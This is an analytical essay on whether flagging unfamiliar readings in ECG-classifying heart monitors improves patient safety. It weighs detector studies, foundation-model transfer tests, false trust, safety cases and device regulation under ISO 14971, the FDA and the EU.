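Flagging unfamiliar readings uses battery power and staff time, and it withholds some correct answers. The argument that it makes patients safer despite these costs has five premises:

1. Unfamiliar readings will occur in ordinary use.
2. The classifier will answer some of them wrongly, without any warning.
3. Those errors will harm patients.
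4. A detector can catch a useful share of them at a bearable false-flag rate.
5. Whoever receives the flag will do better than the classifier.

The argument depends on all five premises. A perfect detector prevents no harm if nobody reads its flags, and an expert reviewer can't help with events that the detector misses.

### Objections to each premise

Unfamiliar readings will occur even if a manufacturer tries to prevent them by limiting who may use the device, as Apple does when it advises people with other known arrhythmias against using its ECG app. Such limits exclude only conditions that people know they have, and many people wear a monitor to find out whether they have one. A wearer can also develop a new arrhythmia years after buying the watch. It is much less clear how often dangerous unfamiliar readings occur.

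The claim that the resulting errors are silent is more debatable, because classifiers often become less certain on unfamiliar readings. Jabareen (2026), in *From clinic to couch*, trained networks on varying mixtures of ECGs from clinics, long-term recorders and patients' homes. The networks were more uncertain, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout, when the type of recording differed from most of the training data. A system could use that uncertainty as its warning, without a separate detector, but a classifier that is less certain on average still makes many confident errors. The ensembles that Barandas and colleagues tested were clearly less certain about unseen infarctions, yet the system accepted more than a third of those infarctions.

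The premise about harm has the least direct evidence. The documented deaths and injuries involved monitors that failed to deliver results, and a missed arrhythmia doesn't always leave the wearer worse off than having no monitor at all. Someone who would never have seen a doctor loses nothing when a watch misses an event, but the watch does harm if a person with symptoms stays home because it gave no alert. This objection is weaker for a prescribed patch, since a doctor may choose the patch instead of closer observation, and the patient then depends on it.

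There is more evidence on whether detectors catch unfamiliar readings than on any other premise, and for unseen diseases it is discouraging. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of familiar readings, the best detectors in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests would catch roughly a fifth to a third of readings from unseen diseases. The best defense of this premise is that detectors catch nearly all unusable signals. A manufacturer could justify a detector on those grounds alone, but would then have to say that it is mainly a noise detector.

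Reviewers make mistakes too. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* (Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues, 2026), six physicians trained in ECG interpretation labelled 600 ten-second segments from intensive care patients in Amsterdam, with two physicians per segment. The median kappa between pairs for atrial fibrillation was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each physician sees atrial fibrillation in 20% of segments, the two would agree on 68% of segments by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 means that they agree on about 84%.

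However, these physicians had only ten seconds of recording, often from just two leads. A clinician who receives a flag can look at earlier windows, phone the patient or order a twelve-lead ECG. The clinician also doesn't have to name the condition, since recognising that the patient needs another test may be enough. This advantage disappears if the clinic has hundreds of flags to read each day.

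### How the premises multiply

Suppose 100 dangerous events of an unseen kind occur among a monitor's users. The classifier silently mislabels 60 of them, the detector flags half of those, and review resolves 80% of the flags. If every silent error would otherwise cause harm, the number of harms averted is

$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 24$$

and 36 harms remain. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any study. They show that three fairly favourable rates still leave more than half of the harm in place. If only half of the silent errors would have caused harm, flagging would avert 12 harms and leave 18.

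The table varies the example. On average, the detectors would catch about a quarter of unseen diseases at a 5% false-flag rate, and 2% at a threshold strict enough to limit false flags to five a day.

| Scenario | Silent errors | Flagged | Harms averted by flagging | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 30 | 24 | 36 |
| Detector catches a quarter | 60 | 15 | 12 | 48 |
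| Detector catches 2% | 60 | about 1 | about 1 | about 59 |
| A better classifier halves silent errors, no detector | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Better classifier and original detector | 30 | 15 | 12 | 18 |

Halving the original classifier's silent errors prevents more harms than adding the detector to it. Which is better in practice depends on how hard each is to achieve.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate applies to the events left over from the step before. The detector's rate must therefore be its rate on silently mislabelled events, which may be lower than its rate on all unseen events. An unseen disease that closely resembles one in the training data is likely to fool both the classifier and the detector. Suppose the classifier silently mislabels 60 of 100 events, and the detector flags 30% of those 60 and 70% of the other 40. The detector then flags 46 events in total. Using 46%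 in the formula would give an estimate of about 22 averted harms, but the true number is about 14.

The formula also leaves out the burden of false flags. If the 100 events occur over 1,000 patient-years, five false flags per patient per day add up to about 1.8 million. Even if the detector still averted 24 harms at that threshold, it would raise roughly 76,000 false flags for each harm averted.

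### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should look for the classifier's errors rather than for unfamiliar readings, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar reading and wrong about a familiar one. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. The ideal monitor rejects all the inputs that the model gets wrong and no others.

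In one example, brightening pictures of everyday objects by a factor of two lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all of these pictures as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. The equivalent for a heart monitor is a new sensor patch on which the classifier still works well.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the true labels. Across 18 tests with new kinds of object, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which it accepts by design. The researchers warn that excellent detection results can therefore give a false sense of safety.

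The share of errors that flagging catches depends heavily on how common unfamiliar readings are. If a day has 8,640 windows, ten of them unfamiliar, and the classifier gets all ten wrong along with 2% of the familiar ones, it makes about 183 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar readings would catch ten of those errors, or about 5%.

One good reply to this objection is that a monitor can use the classifier's own confidence to catch errors on familiar readings, where Zhang and colleagues found it works fairly well, and use a detector for unfamiliar ones. A classifier that must choose one label can't be right about a disease with no label. For the same reason, Guérin and colleagues found that every rejection of a new kind of object prevented an error.

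Another reply is that a manufacturer can measure the error rate on familiar readings before release and tell doctors, who can then allow for an error rate of, say, 2%. The manufacturer has no such figure for readings unlike any in its tests, so flagging them lets doctors know that the published accuracy may not apply.

Errors are also an awkward target for heart monitors, because answering "no" to atrial fibrillation during ventricular tachycardia is correct. A monitor that flags only errors should therefore accept the reading, even though someone needs to see it. Counting any answer that leaves out a dangerous condition as an error would fix this, but the monitor would then have to detect unseen conditions again.

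Yang and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by defining a detector's targets as inputs to which the model cannot generalise, or to which its designers don't want it to generalise. This definition includes a new disease but excludes a new sensor patch on which the classifier still works.

In practice, the disagreement is mostly about how to test detectors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the same methods often serve both purposes, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. Guérin and colleagues found that the ranking of six monitors changed with the choice of test. A study of heart signals could easily report both results if its test data included unseen diseases as well as ordinary errors.

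In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept unfamiliarity as a goal but argue that common detectors don't measure it. Confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which trained label to assign. Feature-based scores measure whether a reading lies far from the training data in features the classifier learned for another purpose.

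They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, they also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The oracle could not fully separate them either, and its AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of unfamiliar images even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

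Common fixes have limits too. Li and colleagues point out that the different versions of a classifier in an ensemble agree more as the amount of familiar data grows, so with enough data they would no longer disagree about unfamiliar readings either. They also added an "unseen" label to a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, and trained that label on cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly labeled bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unseen, but not hamsters and mice. A heart classifier with an "other" label would probably have the same difficulty with rhythms unlike any of its "other" examples.

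The criticism extends to models of the signal's density. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar readings follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, both with an SD of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of familiar readings gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A detector that wrongly places the centre of the familiar readings far to the left gives higher scores to readings further right, and its AUROC is 0.92, so it detects unfamiliar readings better even though its density model is less accurate.

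This example weakens the safety argument less than it seems to. If the unfamiliar readings had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the exact model's would stay at 0.86. The exact density is therefore a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know in which direction the next unfamiliar readings will differ. Li and colleagues are right that no score based only on familiar data can be best against every kind of unfamiliar reading, but for the safety argument, a detector only has to be useful. Detectors of unusable signals show that a score can work very well even when it measures something slightly different from what we want to know.

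### Broader training as an alternative

Manufacturers could instead reduce the number of unfamiliar readings by training their models on more varied data. The most ambitious version uses foundation models, which learn general features from hundreds of thousands to millions of ECGs and then a particular task from a smaller labelled dataset. Tests published in 2026 suggest that this helps, but that a model trained on hospital ECGs can still fail badly in a new setting.

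In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) trained seven published foundation models to label twelve-lead recordings from PTB-XL, then tested them without retraining on recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch. AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks recordings with a given rhythm above those without it, ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 on the handheld device and from 0.48 to 0.70 on the patch. The same models averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 on twelve-lead hospital benchmarks.

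The thresholds transferred even less well. Coppola and colleagues chose each model's threshold for atrial fibrillation so that the model correctly ruled out the condition in 90% of the hospital recordings without it. On the handheld recordings, four of the seven models then labelled almost everything as atrial fibrillation, and the other three detected at most 11% of the recordings that had it. A doctor would soon notice a model that flagged almost everyone, but the patients missed by the other three would look healthy.

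Much of the problem came from the missing leads. Six of the models require twelve leads, so the researchers filled the missing ones with zeros. They also designed a model, RELAY, which processes only the leads that a device records. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the handheld device and 0.82 on the patch, although it too was trained only on hospital ECGs. In a separate experiment, filling missing leads with zeros instead of leaving them out lowered RELAY's AUROC by about 6 percentage points. Better model design can therefore make a new device's readings less unfamiliar to the model, even without data from that device.

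RELAY still has clear weaknesses. With the hospital threshold, its specificity for atrial fibrillation was only 41% on the handheld recordings and 73% on the patch recordings. No model had an AUROC above 0.58 for early atrial beats recorded by the patch.

Galanty and colleagues tested a foundation model in intensive care. The public version, trained to label rhythms on another hospital's ECGs, detected 96.5% of atrial fibrillation, but only 35.9% of its atrial fibrillation detections were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.52. Retraining it on two public datasets with more consistent labels raised the score to 0.81, and adding 8,500 local segments, labelled from nurses' notes, raised it to 0.83.

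Most of the improvement came before the model was trained on any of the hospital's own data, so unfamiliar signals can't have been the whole problem. The quality of the original labels probably mattered a lot. This supports better training, since a detector would have flagged readings that a retrained model could label correctly. But the retrained models had no separate label for paced rhythms or atrial flutter, and they still misclassified some paced rhythms as normal and some atrial flutter as atrial fibrillation.

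The third test used people who were unusually fit. In *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening*, Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested three foundation models on a clinical dataset and on 43 professional footballers. AUROC was 0.94 to 0.97 on the clinical dataset and 0.73 to 0.84 on the footballers. None of the models detected any of the 18 recordings labelled "bundle branch block" or the 17 labelled "bradycardia", a slow heart rate. The predicted probability was below 0.1 for 94% to 100% of these cases, so lowering the threshold a little would not have helped.

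Overlapping labels explain part of what looks like strong evidence of silent errors. The same models found at least 89% of the recordings labelled "sinus bradycardia", which is also a slow heart rate, and between 25% and 74% of those with more specific labels for right bundle branch block. The models may often have recognised the pattern but used a different label from the one the researchers counted. The sample is also small, and a single cardiologist labelled it.

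More data from the right setting clearly helps. In Jabareen's study, adding home recordings to the training data raised accuracy on home recordings from 91.7% to 94.8%, which cuts the error rate by more than a third. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) report in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* that the mixture of data matters as well as the amount. Broader training seems the better remedy for known conditions on new devices or in new populations, but it can't supply examples of a disease nobody thought to include, and it doesn't help when an electrode is loose.

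The two remedies can also conflict. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%. A heart classifier trained this way might flag more unseen diseases but classify recordings from a new patch less accurately. Keeping the detector separate from the classifier avoids that problem.

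### False trust

A detector can make people trust unflagged results too much. If a screen shows a warning beside some results, people may naturally assume the others are fine.

The lack of a flag is usually weak evidence. Suppose a wearer has fainted, and a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that the recording shows a condition the classifier doesn't know. The detector catches half of such recordings and accepts 95% of familiar ones. If it raises no flag, the chance falls only to

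$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 12\%$$

which is far too high to send the patient home.

False trust could even cancel the benefit of flagging. In the example with 60 silent errors, suppose that doctors without a detector check every result and catch a third of the errors, preventing 20 harms. With a detector, they check only flagged results and prevent 24 harms, a net gain of only 4. If they had kept checking the unflagged results as before, they would have prevented 34. If doctors had been catching half of the errors without a detector, adding one and checking only flagged results would make patients less safe.

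This argument is more about how to use a detector than whether to have one. Careful wording on the screen would help, and clinics can review a random sample of unflagged windows, which keeps staff in the habit of checking and lets them estimate how much the detector misses. For a rare event, though, the sample would have to be very large. If the detector missed five of a day's 8,640 windows, a random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them.

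### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for decades. In medicine, the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, and an English standard for health software requires manufacturers to write one.

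A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this patch is acceptably safe for monitoring adults at home for two weeks". The manufacturer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and lists the assumptions that connect them. The five premises would form one branch of this case, and writing them down makes gaps in the evidence easy to see. For example, a detector's AUROC is evidence that it catches unfamiliar readings, but not that a clinician will read a flag in time.

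The amount of evidence for each claim also matters. Suppose a manufacturer tests a detector on recordings from 30 patients with an unseen disease and it flags all 30. The true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a detector that misses 9.5% of such patients has a 5% chance of flagging all 30. The test also covers only one disease, and although results for other withheld diseases would make the case more convincing, they can't prove anything about a disease that nobody tested.

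The type of test matters as well. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* recommends testing first on separate patients from the same source, then on later recordings, other institutions and other countries. Random splits of one dataset can't establish that a model works elsewhere. *From wrist to heart* adds that a test on another dataset doesn't show that a model works on another device if the hardware is similar, or if researchers made the "wearable" signals from conventional ECGs. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes tests on ECGs from several outside hospitals, including 218,776 from one hospital. Such tests are good evidence for use in hospitals, but a safety case for a watch would need recordings from the watch.

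### Device standards and law

Rules for medical devices centre on intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says the device is for and who should use it. A reading can be unfamiliar and still fall within that use. For example, a person with an undiagnosed arrhythmia may be an intended user even though the classifier has no label for the arrhythmia. The manufacturer can't then dismiss the reading as outside the device's intended use.

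The main international standard for risk management, ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019), requires manufacturers to identify hazards in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a person with a pacemaker ignoring the instructions. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Guidance on the standard splits that probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm, much like the multiplication above.

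ISO 14971 also sets an order of preference for reducing risk. Manufacturers should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and finally provide warnings and user training. Training the classifier more broadly makes the design safer, a detector is a protective measure, and a line in the manual about pacemakers is a warning. The standard doesn't require a detector, but a manufacturer that relied on the manual alone would have to explain why nothing better was practicable. A companion document from 2023, AAMI TIR34971, applies the standard to machine learning and covers the risk that users will trust a system too much.

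In the United States, the FDA's regulation for over-the-counter ECG software requires clinical testing under the expected conditions of use. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may not work as expected, and the manufacturer must show that users understand the results and know when to seek medical care. These requirements address false reassurance quite directly, but they don't specify what the software must do when one of the situations described in the labelling occurs. Since February 2026, the FDA's general quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to manage risk while developing and producing a device.

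The FDA's more specific guidance on AI is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes the 67-page document, which covers a device's whole life, including its data, user interface and risks after release. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which it will publish as resources permit. In October 2026, AI was still among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Manufacturers do not have to follow FDA guidance, even when it is final.

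FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI device. A plan could allow the manufacturer to collect flagged recordings, have cardiologists label them and retrain the classifier without a new application each time. The plan would have to specify how to test each new version, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. Flags would then be useful for retraining even when they arrive too late to help the patient who triggered them.

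The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This favours including a detector that catches unusable signals with little downside, but gives a manufacturer grounds to leave out one that would flag hundreds of normal windows a day. Like ISO 14971, the regulation requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse and to put safer design before warnings.

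The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Most software that interprets heart rhythms is in this category. Training data must be sufficiently representative of the people and settings for which the system is intended. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, and its instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health. The people who oversee it must be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A detector for unfamiliar readings could help meet several of these requirements, but the Act doesn't require one.

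As of late 2026, these requirements don't yet apply to heart monitors. They were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so manufacturers have to assess the risk of a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar reading.
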